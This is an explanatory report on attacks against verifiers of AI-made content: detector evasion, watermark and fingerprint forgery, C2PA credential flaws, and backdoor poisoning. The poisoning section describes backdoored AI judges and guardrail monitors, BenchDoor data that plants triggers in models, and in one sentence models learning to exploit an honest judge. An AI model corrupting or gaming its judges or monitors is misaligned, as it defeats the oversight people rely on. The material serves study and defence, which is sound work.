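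The humanizer had the opposite effect on Jev, a general-purpose model that picks between options and gives each a probability. Wang and colleagues asked Jev whether a human or an AI had produced the text, and its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86 after the humanizer was applied. Jev did best on these passages, but at a threshold of 0.5 it also labeled 24% of the human originals as AI, which would be intolerable in a misconduct case.

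The two perplexity-based detectors did worst on the newest material. On 38 passages published in 2026 and rewritten by two models from that year, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, the detectors' AUROCs were 0.39 and 0.37. A value below 0.5 means they tended to score the human original as more AI-like than the AI rewrite. Removing differences in layout made the results slightly worse. Wang and colleagues don't know the cause, but the unusual style they asked for may have contributed. A university that chose one of these detectors for its strong results on older AI text could be badly misled.

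### Is there a limit to detection?

Evasion may persist even as detectors improve, because they may never catch all rewritten text. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues argued in *Can AI-generated text be reliably detected?* (2023) that any detector's performance has a limit, which depends on the total variation distance between human and AI text.

The argument takes three steps:

1. A detector sorts all possible texts into those it flags and those it doesn't. TV is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any such group of texts, so the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most TV.
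2. The TPR also can't exceed 1. At any given FPR, the highest possible TPR is therefore FPR + TV or 1, whichever is smaller.
3. The AUROC equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1. Averaging the limit from step 2 gives:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. A university that wants few false accusations is even more limited, because at an FPR of 1% the TPR can be at most 21%. If TV is 0.9, the AUROC can be as high as 0.995, so the formula rules out very little.

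The mathematics is correct, but people dispute whether TV is small or will become small. Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to shrink as language models got better at imitating human writing, and argued that rewriting could reduce it further.

Nobody can measure TV directly for real essays, but the formula can be used in reverse to calculate a minimum TV from a detector's measured AUROC. In tests by Perrone and Romano, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.990 on unaltered AI text, which implies a TV of at least about 0.86. Its AUROC on human text that an AI had reworded was 0.874, which implies a TV of at least about 0.50. The true values could be higher, since a better detector might exist.

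Those tests used fairly small models, whose text may be easier to detect. But Epoch AI's results for commercial detectors imply that TV was close to 1 for text that AI models wrote from a basic prompt. So far, better models have not made ordinary AI text undetectable, perhaps because developers train them to be helpful rather than to write like a random person. The same detectors did worse when a model imitated a particular author, so the argument is stronger when someone tries to disguise the text.

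The main reply to Sadasivan and colleagues is that a detector may have more than one text to work with. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues made this case in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). Even if each text contains only weak evidence, the evidence accumulates. For n independent texts from the same source, a standard inequality guarantees that the best detector's average error is no more than:

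½ × (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the best detector misclassifies 40% of texts when it judges them one at a time. If it can judge 100 texts together, its error is at most 6.5%, and with 200 it is below 1%. If rewriting halves TV to 0.1, the detector needs about 400 texts to guarantee the same 6.5% limit. Detection becomes impossible only if TV falls to 0, but it can become impractical much sooner.

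This helps a platform that suspects one account of posting hundreds of AI-written reviews. It helps a teacher much less, because for one essay, or even ten, the formula guarantees nothing better than the 40% error for a single text. The texts must also be independent and all come from the same source, whereas a student might write some essays and generate others. A longer essay helps, since an ideal detector can never do worse with more text. But the sentences of one essay depend on each other, so they don't count as separate texts. The formula also shows only that a good detector is possible, not that anyone has built one.

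### Images

AI image generators leave faint patterns in their pictures, and researchers use these "fingerprints" to identify which generator made an image. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested how well 14 fingerprinting methods withstand attack, using 12 generators that produce small pictures of faces. On unaltered images, the methods named the right generator between 24% and 98% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

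Yao and Juarez tested two kinds of attack. In a removal attack, the attacker changes an image so that the method no longer identifies the true generator. In a forgery attack, the attacker changes it so that the method identifies a specific wrong generator, which could be used to blame an innocent company. The changes had to be too small to see. Yao and Juarez attacked only images that the method had originally identified correctly, so their success rates don't include errors the method made without an attack.

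The attackers also varied in how much they knew. The strongest had full access to the fingerprinting method. Others knew only which generators the method could choose between, and built a substitute for it to practise on. The weakest knew nothing about the method and applied a single everyday edit: slight noise, blur, JPEG compression or resizing. The table uses the most successful attack on each method at each level of knowledge.

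| What the attacker knew | Removal: success rate across methods | Removal: methods beaten more than half the time | Forgery: success rate across methods | Forgery: methods beaten more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole method | 31% to 100% | 13 of 14 | 3% to nearly 100% | 6 of 14 |
| Only the possible generators | 2% to nearly 100% | 9 of 14 | 0% to 26% | 0 of 14 |
| Nothing (everyday edits) | 1% to 99% | 6 of 14 | Not tested | Not tested |

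Removal is easier because it succeeds with any wrong answer, while forgery needs one particular wrong answer out of 11. The results for everyday edits are the most worrying, because people compress and resize images all the time without meaning to hide anything. In the University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack study finds*, Yao said the team had expected sophisticated attacks to work but was surprised at how much damage simple edits did.

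The more accurate methods tended to be easier to attack. The most accurate one identified 98% of unaltered images, but attackers with full access beat it every time, and attackers who couldn't see how it worked and had to use a substitute beat it 78% of the time. Two less accurate methods identified 67% and 64% of unaltered images, but removal with a substitute succeeded against them only 10% and 2% of the time. Attackers with full access still beat these two methods 100% and 91% of the time, so the methods' security depended on keeping their details secret.

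The middle row probably overstates the danger somewhat. Yao and Juarez tried each attack at six different strengths and counted the attack as a success if any of the six worked. An attacker without access to the real method wouldn't know which of the six images to use.

The study also doesn't show that the altered images would pass as real photographs. If a method attributes an image to the wrong generator, it still treats the image as AI-made. Yao and Juarez acknowledge that other tools may still recognise an image as AI-generated after its fingerprint is removed. They argue that fingerprints should be a fallback for images without a watermark, which is a more reliable signal when intact.

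A watermark doesn't always stay intact, however. In July 2026 Meta released a preview of a tool that looks for Content Seal, the invisible watermark in every picture from its Muse Image generator. Meta's website said the tool could recognise these pictures even after cropping. Vyas and Davis (2026) report in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* that Reuters tested the tool on 40 of the pictures. It recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

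Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. Forty images are enough to show a serious weakness, though the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be between about 40% and 70%. Smaller crops might do less harm, but Reuters didn't report results for any.

Sarah Barrington, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great improvement on catching none. That's reasonable for labeling most of the AI images that people share casually, but less reassuring for catching deliberate deception, because people who intend to deceive are the most likely to crop the image first. The tool can also do harm if users take its failure to find the watermark as evidence that a picture is real.

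### Traces left by removing a watermark

A person who removes a watermark usually wants the image to pass as an ordinary picture, but the removal may leave detectable traces. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) tested six recent removal methods for such traces. For each method, they trained a detector to distinguish images the method had processed from images it hadn't. At a false positive rate of about 1%, every detector caught at least 99% of the processed images. A single detector trained on all six methods caught 97.6%.

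Goonatilake and Ateniese took care to rule out simpler explanations. They gave both groups of images the same file format, for example, so that the detectors couldn't rely on it. They also applied everyday edits such as cropping and compression to some images in both groups.

They then put 750 watermarked images through five of the removal methods. Only one image lost its watermark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped the detector. When they altered the output of one method to fool the detector, nearly all of those images escaped it. But a newly trained detector could tell them from ordinary images perfectly.

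This gives defenders a second chance, but only under favourable conditions. Each detector was trained on labelled output from the same removal method it was tested on, so the results don't show that it would detect other methods. Goonatilake and Ateniese also proved that a remover could in theory leave no trace if it replaced an image's fine detail with exactly the kind found in ordinary images, though no method they tested came close.

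Even a perfect detector of this kind would not help with the cropped pictures in the Reuters test. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained their detectors to treat cropping as an everyday edit, since people often crop innocent photographs. Such a detector would probably treat an AI image that lost its watermark through cropping like any other cropped picture.

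## Forged signals and false accusations

In evasion, the attacker hides or removes the signal a verifier looks for, so the verifier finds nothing. In forgery, the attacker puts that signal on an item that shouldn't have it, and the verifier works as designed and detects it.

Who is harmed by a false signal depends on what the signal indicates. An AI generator's watermark indicates that an image is AI-generated, so someone who copies it onto a real photograph can get the photograph condemned as fake. This harms the photographer, or anyone who needs the picture as evidence. Someone can also obtain a provenance credential, which indicates authenticity, for an AI image. The fake can then be certified as real, which harms the people who believe it.

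*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a watermark's robustness, its ability to survive editing and attempts at removal, from its security, which means that only authorised people can add it. A robust watermark without security is unreliable, because attackers can copy it from one image to another. Robustness may even make the problem worse, since the copied mark should survive cropping and compression about as well as a real one.

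### Making human writing look like AI

Most AI text detectors don't look for a planted signal, but someone can still alter human writing so that detectors flag it as AI-generated. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested how often this works. They altered 1,440 human texts and 720 AI texts from each of two public collections, RAID and DetectRL. The alterations ranged from misspellings to a full rewrite, with 11 types used on the RAID texts and seven on the DetectRL texts.

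They ran nine detectors on the results, including Binoculars, three versions of Fast-DetectGPT that used different language models for scoring, and the trained networks RADAR and RoBERTa. They used half of the unaltered human texts to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. On the other half, the detectors flagged an average of 1.1% in RAID and 0.9% in DetectRL, so the thresholds were sound and any large increase came from the alterations.

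On RAID, misspellings, extra spaces, swapped numbers and missing articles in human text never raised a detector's false positive rate above about 2%. Three other alterations had much larger effects. The table shows the share of altered human texts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Invisible characters (RAID) | Invisible characters (DetectRL) | Look-alike letters (RAID) | AI paraphrase (RAID) |
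|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Log-rank | 81% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars | 62% | 31% | 0% | 14% |
| Lastde | 10% | 68% | 71% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 2% | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0% | 0% | 13% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0% | 0% | 70% | 7% |
| RADAR | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Invisible characters take up no space on the page, and look-alike letters come from other alphabets, so a teacher would notice neither. The low figures for RADAR and RoBERTa are not reassuring, because these two detectors also missed almost all AI text that contained invisible characters, which means they were passing nearly everything as human-written.

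Shill and Nandi motivate their study partly with innocent changes, such as formatting and grammar correction. But the invisible characters in their tests were much denser than those an honest writer would likely pick up by copying a paragraph from a website. In the altered RAID texts, essentially no three-character sequence from the original remained intact. The near-100% rates are therefore better evidence of what someone could do to another person's document than of what happens by accident. The everyday risk is closer to the result for human texts from DetectRL that an AI had polished. Binoculars flagged 14% of those, though whether these flags are false accusations depends on whether the rules allow such help.

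Very short texts can cause false accusations without any tampering. RADAR flagged 61% of human-written texts that researchers had simply cut to 50 words. Binoculars did not have this problem, so a school checking short exam answers needs to know how its own detector handles them.

### Does a better detector accuse more people?

Fast-DetectGPT uses a language model to judge how predictable a text is. Shill and Nandi replaced GPT-Neo with the detector's default, a stronger pair of Falcon-7B models. On unaltered RAID texts, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.854, but the detector also flagged 99.9% of human texts containing invisible characters, up from 2%. On DetectRL, the AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.942, and the share of altered human texts flagged rose from 1% to 99%.

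The paper's own results don't support its conclusion that "a stronger detector is a worse accuser" as a general rule. With look-alike letters, the weakest backbone, GPT-2, flagged 70% of human texts, while Falcon-7B flagged 23% and GPT-Neo 1%. The difference probably depends on how each model processes the unusual characters, which may have little to do with its overall quality. Still, a developer who upgrades the backbone and retests only on clean text could make the detector much more prone to false accusations without noticing.

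### Why a one-sided test hides the problem

Researchers who test a detector's robustness usually alter only the AI texts. Shill and Nandi compare two versions of the AUROC:

- one-sided: unaltered human text against altered AI text
- two-sided: altered human text against altered AI text

An alteration that makes all writing look more like AI can raise the one-sided score. The detector then appears to have improved because it is detecting the alteration.

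On a scale where the average human text scores 0 and the average AI text scores 1, invisible characters raised the human average by 2.3 and the AI average by 1.4 in one of their examples. A one-sided test compares the altered AI texts, now averaging 2.4, with unaltered human texts, so the gap looks more than twice as wide as before. But the altered human texts average 2.3, only 0.1 below the altered AI texts.

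The log-likelihood detector, which scores how probable a text's words are, had an AUROC of 0.752 on unaltered RAID texts. On texts altered with invisible characters, its one-sided AUROC was a nearly perfect 0.996, but its two-sided AUROC was 0.576, not much better than chance. Across both collections, 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration showed a one-sided gain, 31 of them statistically significant. The two-sided test showed no significant gains and 93 significant losses.

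The two-sided AUROC, measured after altering both human and AI texts, can also mislead. A student who used AI may swap words to avoid detection, but a student who didn't has little reason to, so altering only the AI texts is a more realistic test of this kind of evasion. Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.67 when synonyms replaced words in the AI texts alone, but only to 0.80 when they replaced words in both.

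It's better to fix the detector's threshold and report both the share of altered AI texts it catches and the share of altered human texts it flags. Shill and Nandi recommend this too. A university can then weigh each risk by how likely it thinks each kind of alteration is.

### Paraphrasing and cleaning

Paraphrasing hid AI text less well than its reputation suggests. Shill and Nandi used DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that had defeated detectors in earlier research. On RAID, the one-sided AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, apparently because DIPPER leaves recognisable patterns of its own. All nine caught less AI text at the fixed threshold, but the drop was modest for the better detectors. Binoculars, for example, fell from 74% to 68%. On DetectRL, Binoculars caught slightly more AI text after paraphrasing than before.

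This result covers only one paraphraser applied once. Translating DetectRL's AI texts into another language and back cut Binoculars' true positive rate from 73% to 9%, and Shill and Nandi cite other work in which paraphrasers built for evasion still succeed. Ordinary rewording no longer reliably evades most detectors, but a determined person can still try back-translation or a purpose-built paraphraser.

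Cleaning the text before scoring it is a simple remedy for the character tricks. Shill and Nandi deleted invisible characters, replaced look-alike letters with the ordinary ones and converted the text to a standard form. This exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters, and the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate on these texts fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. Catch rates for text with look-alike letters returned to between 86% and 104% of their original levels, depending on the detector.

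Cleaning text too thoroughly can also cause errors. Cleaning with a table of 47 look-alike letters caused no extra false accusations, but using the full Unicode list of 1,861 changed 15% of unaltered RAID texts and made four of the nine detectors flag more innocent writers.

Cleaning can't reverse synonym substitution, because nothing distinguishes a substituted synonym from any other ordinary word. Replacing about a fifth of the words cut Binoculars' true positive rate from 74% to 30% while mostly keeping the meaning. These substitutions almost never caused a false accusation, since they made human text look more human. The alterations that most often got innocent people flagged were therefore also the easiest to undo, while synonym substitution remains a way to evade detection.

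Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every text before scoring it, hoping to override any changes an attacker had made, but this made detection worse. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on unaltered text fell from 0.95 to 0.81 because the paraphraser's style replaced much of the evidence about who had written the original.

All nine detectors are public, and the texts are in English and date from 2024 or earlier. For eight of the nine detectors, the choice of AI model mattered more than any alteration, so the exact rates may not apply to current chatbots. A commercial detector that already cleans its input would resist the character tricks. Buyers should ask vendors whether their detectors do so, because they can't infer this from an error rate on clean text.

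### Copying a watermark onto a real photograph

Forgers can fake evidence of AI origin more directly in images. Many image generators work on a compressed numerical version of a picture, called its latent representation, and convert it to pixels at the end. A semantic watermark is a pattern the generator builds into the image during this process. Researchers had considered such marks especially hard to remove.

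In 2025 Andreas Müller and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum showed that attackers could forge the watermarks used to identify AI images. The university's *Security vulnerability in AI image recognition* describes two attacks. In the first, the attacker alters a real photograph until its latent representation resembles that of a watermarked AI image. The photograph looks almost the same, with slightly shifted edges and a little blurring, but the decoder now finds the watermark in it. In the second, the attacker uses a watermarked image to generate new pictures, of any subject, that carry the same watermark.

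Each attack needs only one watermarked image, and both worked on generators with different designs. A secret key may not prevent this kind of forgery, because the attacker copies an existing mark instead of creating one.

The first attack means that a positive result shows only that a picture contains the pattern. It is good evidence of AI origin only if outsiders can't add the pattern. A platform that labels holiday pictures can probably accept this risk, since few people would bother to forge the pattern on them, but a court or newsroom examining a photograph of a crime has more reason to worry.

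The photographer could show that the original file has no watermark. That would help but might not settle the dispute. Attackers can also remove watermarks, so an accuser could reply that the clean copy is the altered one. The photographer would then need other evidence, such as the camera's raw file or another witness's picture.

The second attack produces images that really are AI-made, so a verdict of "AI" would be correct, but the watermark may point to the wrong source. Cao and colleagues note that a watermark can identify a model or user. Someone could therefore make an abusive image appear to come from another company or customer.

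Some kinds of mark may not be as easy to forge as others. Forging the generator fingerprints in the previous section, for example, was usually much harder than removing them. Müller and colleagues said in 2025 that there were no effective defences against their attacks on semantic watermarks, but systems with a different design may not have the same weakness.

### The dispute over SynthID

Google's SynthID, by contrast, marks the finished picture. In April 2026 a software developer with the username Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered it. According to AI Productivity's *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered*, the developer published code that could supposedly strip the watermark from AI images and insert it into ordinary photographs.

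Google denied that its SynthID watermarking system had been reverse-engineered. The journalist Jess Weatherbed's verdict was "Kind of, but not really" (Weatherbed (2026), in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*). Neither the disputed claim nor Google's denial is good evidence of whether anyone can forge a SynthID mark.

Removing a watermark and inserting one need separate tests, because a developer could weaken a watermark enough to hide it without understanding it well enough to reproduce it. To show insertion, someone would have to take photographs that Google's decoder does not flag, add the supposed mark, and show that the decoder then flags them as AI-made. A single false flag on a real photograph would prove little, since Google's tool has flagged real photographs that nobody had attacked.

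If outsiders could reliably insert the mark, people could challenge any positive result, including the correct ones. This matters because so many images have the mark.

### What a provenance credential proves

A provenance credential is supposed to let people show that a genuine picture is genuine. Software in a camera or editing program records statements about the file, such as that it was "created" or "edited". It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and then signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the signer. C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, keeps a list of authorities approved to issue these certificates.

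If all the checks succeed, the viewer learns that the holder of a particular key signed this record for this exact file, and that nobody has altered either since. A trusted time stamp can also show that the file existed by a certain time. The signer is often a device or program, not a named person. C2PA bases its trust decisions on the identity of the "claim generator", the tool that produced the record.

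A valid signature does not prove that the record is true. C2PA (2025) states that credentials make no "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". A signer can lie or leave something out, and the signature will still be valid.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) took 500 AI-generated images and added an invisible watermark that marked each one as AI-made. They then signed a credential that described each image only as edited in a photo editor. The C2PA specification allows the field that discloses AI origin to be left out, so they didn't have to break any cryptography. The credential and the watermark each passed their own check, although they implied opposite things about where the image came from.

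The experiment makes the attack look slightly easier than it would be in practice. Nemecek and colleagues signed the images with a certificate they had issued themselves. A checker that consults C2PA's list should report that it doesn't recognise the signer, so a real attacker would need an approved tool that leaves out the same information.

They also proposed checking the watermark and the signature together and treating a contradiction as a warning. This correctly classified all 3,500 of their test images, including ones they had compressed or cropped. But it can't catch an AI image that has no watermark or has had it removed. The two signals will also conflict if an attacker copies an AI watermark onto a photograph and then gets it signed, so a conflict shows that something is wrong but not which signal is false.

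A camera's credential can be accurate and still mislead. If someone photographs an AI image on a screen, the camera can correctly record that it took a picture. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a depth measurement meant to confirm that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat picture on a screen. Even this check couldn't show whether a real scene was staged.

Heise's *Photo news* argues that critics make too much of photographed screens, because a credential can also include who took the picture, when and where. Few people would be convinced by a photograph of the US president from an unknown person in a distant village, but many would be by one that a well-known agency photographer took outside the White House. That's fair, but much of the credential's value then comes from the signer's reputation, so it helps less when the only witness to an event is a stranger with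 a camera.

### Nikon's camera flaw

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera add C2PA credentials to photographs. Nikon presented this as a way to protect people in the imaging industry from falsification and manipulation. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken.

The fault was in a mode that combines several exposures into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could include an image from a second camera that had no credentials and sign the result as its own. Horshack later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signature was real, but the camera had applied it to a picture it did not take. The cryptography was intact, as it is when code-signing certificates are stolen.

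Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. It then told registered photographers, in an email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance." This was probably the right decision, because nobody could easily separate the good signatures from the bad ones, but it also removed the proof attached to every genuine picture signed in that period.

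Revocation didn't fully work either. Photographers who had already loaded a certificate could keep signing pictures as long as they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's online service. Nikon warns in its manual that an offline camera will still show a revoked certificate as valid. PetaPixel reported that the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted Horshack's images. The images failed when he made the tools check for revocation. Nikon couldn't fix this alone, because other people maintained the tools.

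C2PA distinguishes its specifications from the products that use them. On that view, Nikon's camera was a faulty product, and the remedy is better testing. C2PA points to its conformance programme, in which manufacturers must show that their products meet security requirements before they appear on a public list. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the specifications themselves fall short.

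The Nikon case partly supports both views. The multiple-exposure fault was Nikon's mistake. But C2PA only recommends that a signing tool include evidence that its certificate hasn't been revoked, partly because cameras are often offline. If checkers don't look for revocation either, a revoked certificate can keep working for a long time.

Heise thought the damage was probably minor, since few people used credentials yet. Horshack also published the flaw instead of exploiting it, and the new function was officially a beta version. But in August 2026, Nikon Rumors noted in *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) that the authenticity service was still off a year later. Nikon released another firmware update for the camera in October, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) doesn't mention credentials.

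Nikon had earlier faced similar reports about a different system. In a notice reproduced in The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory*, Nikon acknowledged that websites had described a way to modify pictures so that its software would authenticate them as unaltered. Those reports were based on a third party's independent analysis of Nikon's products.

### Does forgery damage trust more than evasion?

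Cao and colleagues argue that forgery undermines trust and makes misinformation more credible. Evasion does some of this too, but the two attacks make different verdicts less reliable, as a simple calculation shows.

As the first section explained, a flag multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by TPR divided by FPR. A pass multiplies those odds by (1 − TPR) divided by (1 − FPR). Evasion lowers the TPR, while forging signs of AI origin raises the FPR. Take a detector with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%:

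| Situation | TPR | FPR | A flag multiplies the odds by | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 70% | 1% | 70 | 0.30 |
| Half of the AI items it would have caught evade it | 35% | 1% | 35 | 0.66 |
| Forgers get another 1% of innocent items flagged | 70% | 2% | 35 | 0.31 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are AI-made and a detector would catch 70 of them. Forging AI signals on 9 of the human-made items, or 1%, weakens a flag as evidence that an item is AI-made as much as if half of those 70 items evaded detection. Evasion also makes a pass much weaker evidence that an item is human-made, while forgery hardly affects it.

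Forgery is worse than evasion for anyone who acts mainly on flags, such as a university that punishes students over flagged work. The reverse is true for anyone who acts mainly on passes, such as a newspaper that publishes a picture because a detector found nothing wrong with it.

Forgery is especially damaging to credentials because they are informative almost only when present. Suppose that 5% of genuine pictures have a credential and that 1 fake in 10,000 does. A credential then multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 500. If websites strip half of the credentials from genuine pictures, the factor falls to 250. If forgers instead get credentials onto 1 fake in 1,000, it falls to 50. The absence of a credential means little in any of these cases, since most genuine pictures don't have one.

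These calculations leave out how often people attempt each attack. Every student who hands in AI work has a reason to evade a detector, but few people want to get someone else's honest essay flagged. So evading text detectors is probably the larger problem overall, even if one forgery does more harm. With news photographs and official credentials, a single successful forgery can be valuable enough to justify a lot of effort.

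Forgery can also be harder to repair than evasion. When someone evades a detector, developers can often improve it and recheck old items. Nikon could at least cancel its certificates, though this harmed its honest customers. The owner of a copied watermark may have no similar remedy, because its genuine AI images already contain the same pattern. If its decoder stops accepting the pattern, it will no longer recognise those images either.

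## Poisoned verifiers

In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data developers use to build the verifier, so the verifier is flawed before anyone uses it. Evasion and forgery instead change the item being verified and leave the verifier unchanged.

Some poisoning makes a verifier worse at judging everything, but a backdoor targets only items with a particular feature, called the trigger. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with a chosen verdict, and the verifier learns to give that verdict to any item with the trigger. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, therefore treats backdoor poisoning as a special case of targeted poisoning.

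Attackers can also plant a backdoor without changing the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes attacks that edit a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its architecture. But data poisoning is the most common method in the research literature, and it suits attacks on verifiers because verifier developers often get training data from other people.

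A poisoned verifier is also harder to repair than one that someone has evaded, because retraining it on the same corrupted data would restore the backdoor. The developer may not know there is a problem, since a fake that passes because of a trigger looks like any other item that passed.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually test a verifier on items whose correct verdicts they already know. If a share q of those items contain a trigger that causes a wrong verdict, the result is:

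measured accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on clean items + q × (1 − attack success rate)

The attack success rate is the share of triggered items that get the attacker's verdict. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so this rate does not affect the measured accuracy. A detector that classifies 98% of clean items correctly will score 98% whether its backdoor always works or never does.

Including a few triggered items in a test by luck wouldn't do much to reveal the poisoning. If 1 test item in 1,000 had the trigger and the trigger worked 97% of the time, the measured accuracy would fall by about 0.1 percentage points. In a test of 2,000 items, chance alone typically moves the result by about 0.3 points.

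### Deepfake detectors built on someone else's data

Developers mostly train deepfake detectors on large collections of real and fake faces assembled by others. In *Where the Devil Hides*, Yuan, Dong and Li (2025) tested what a dishonest supplier of such a collection could do. Their attacker could alter images and labels but had no access to the detector or its training process. They used 10,000 real faces, 10,000 fake faces and eight detectors, four of them general image networks and four designed for deepfakes. The trigger was a faint pattern that people would be unlikely to notice.

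In one version, the attacker put the trigger on a tenth of the real images and left them labelled as real. Anyone who checked those labels would have found no mistakes. After training on this data, the detectors mistook 90% to 98% of fakes with the trigger for real images.

In another version, the attacker labelled real images containing the trigger as fake. The detectors then classified at least 98.8% of real faces with the trigger as fake, which an attacker could use to make false accusations. An attacker can therefore use a backdoor for either evasion or forgery, depending on which verdict they choose.

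In both versions, the detectors kept their normal accuracy on images without the trigger. They were right 95% to 99% of the time. None did more than 1.3 percentage points worse than the same detector trained on clean data, and several did slightly better.

A tester would also struggle to guess the trigger, because its pattern depended on a secret passcode of 100 binary digits, which allows about 10³⁰ possibilities. Wrong passcodes fooled the detectors less than 9% of the time, and usually less than 2%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a supplier could sell working triggers to people who want to get deepfakes past a detector, much as other criminals sell code-signing certificates.

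### Judges that favour one model

An AI judge with a backdoor could distort comparisons between AI models. In *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker trains a model to include a trigger in all its answers and poisons the judge's training data so that the judge learns to give high scores to answers that contain the trigger. The attacker can use this backdoor every time the judge grades the model, unlike someone who submits a single fake picture.

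The main experiment used 80 prompts and a judge that scored answers from 1 to 5. The attacker's answers were poor, averaging about 1.5 from an unpoisoned judge and 1.6 from GPT-4o-mini, which graded them separately. After 1% of the judge's training data was poisoned, the judge gave 81% of the answers the top score.

That result assumes an attacker with full control of the training data. Tong and colleagues also tested two weaker attackers. One can only put text on the web and hope that developers collect it. The other is a dishonest annotator, who can write examples and set their scores but can't choose which ones end up in the training data. The table shows, for three kinds of trigger, how often the judge gave the top score when 10% of its training data was poisoned.

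| Attacker's access | Odd word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Annotator | 25% | 85% | 10% |
| Full control | 94% | 63% | 88% |

Before the poisoning, the judge gave the top score to between 0% and 14% of the answers, so web poisoning hardly worked. Tong and colleagues report that it still inflated scores by 20%, or one point on the five-point scale, but this happened with only one trigger. With the other two, the average score fell slightly.

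The annotator's results varied widely. In a separate test, the judge chose the better of two answers instead of giving a score. An annotator using the unusual word gained nothing in this test, while an attacker with full control won 95% of the comparisons, up from 23%.

The poisoning was not always well hidden either. Tong and colleagues measured the judge's ordinary accuracy by how often its scores matched GPT-4o-mini's. Before the attack, they matched 42.5% of the time. The annotator's most successful trigger, writing style, reduced this to 24%, a drop that a routine check might well have caught. When the attacker had full control and used the odd word as the trigger, agreement stayed roughly unchanged.

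Tong and colleagues also poisoned a guardrail model, a type of monitor that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Poisoning 10% of its training data raised the share of unsafe test prompts it labelled as safe from 45% to 83%. Its ordinary accuracy stayed at 92.7%.

These attacks all require a corrupted judge, although a model can also learn to exploit an honest one during training.

### Poisoned data that raises scores

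An attacker who publishes poisoned data still needs someone to use it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied how to make developers want it. Benchmarks verify AI models by scoring them, and developers look for training data that will raise their models' scores. BenchDoor data raises the score of a model trained on it and also plants a backdoor in that model.

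The backdoor is in the model being graded, so BenchDoor does not always poison the verifier itself. But it is the clearest case of an attacker exploiting trust in a verifier. A developer might use a collection of deepfakes simply because few others exist, whatever anyone thinks of deepfake detectors. With BenchDoor, the benchmark score is the reason to adopt the poisoned data, so the more a developer relies on the score, the stronger the reason to use the data.

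Wu and colleagues tested two small models on three tasks, with five combinations of what the attacker controls and how the developer uses it. All 30 configurations raised the benchmark score, by 2 to 53 percentage points, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new items containing the trigger. The attacker had poisoned 2% to 10% of the data.

In a multiple-choice test, one backdoor made the model pick the first option whatever the question. In a test of whether posts were positive or negative, another made it call posts about AI negative. A third made it refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the risk of overdose. Those refusals could hurt people who need that information.

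The largest gains came when the developer cheated by training the model on the benchmark's own test questions. This gave scores of 99% to 100% on two of the tasks, which should make people suspicious.

The more worrying results come from an attacker who leaves the benchmark alone and offers a separate, poisoned training set. Training on it raised scores by 2 to 4 points on the multiple-choice test, 17 to 21 on the posts and 36 to 37 on the refusal task, and the backdoor worked 92% to 100% of the time. The benchmark scores are correct, because the clean examples in the set make the model better at what the benchmark measures. Adding more poison reduced the gain.

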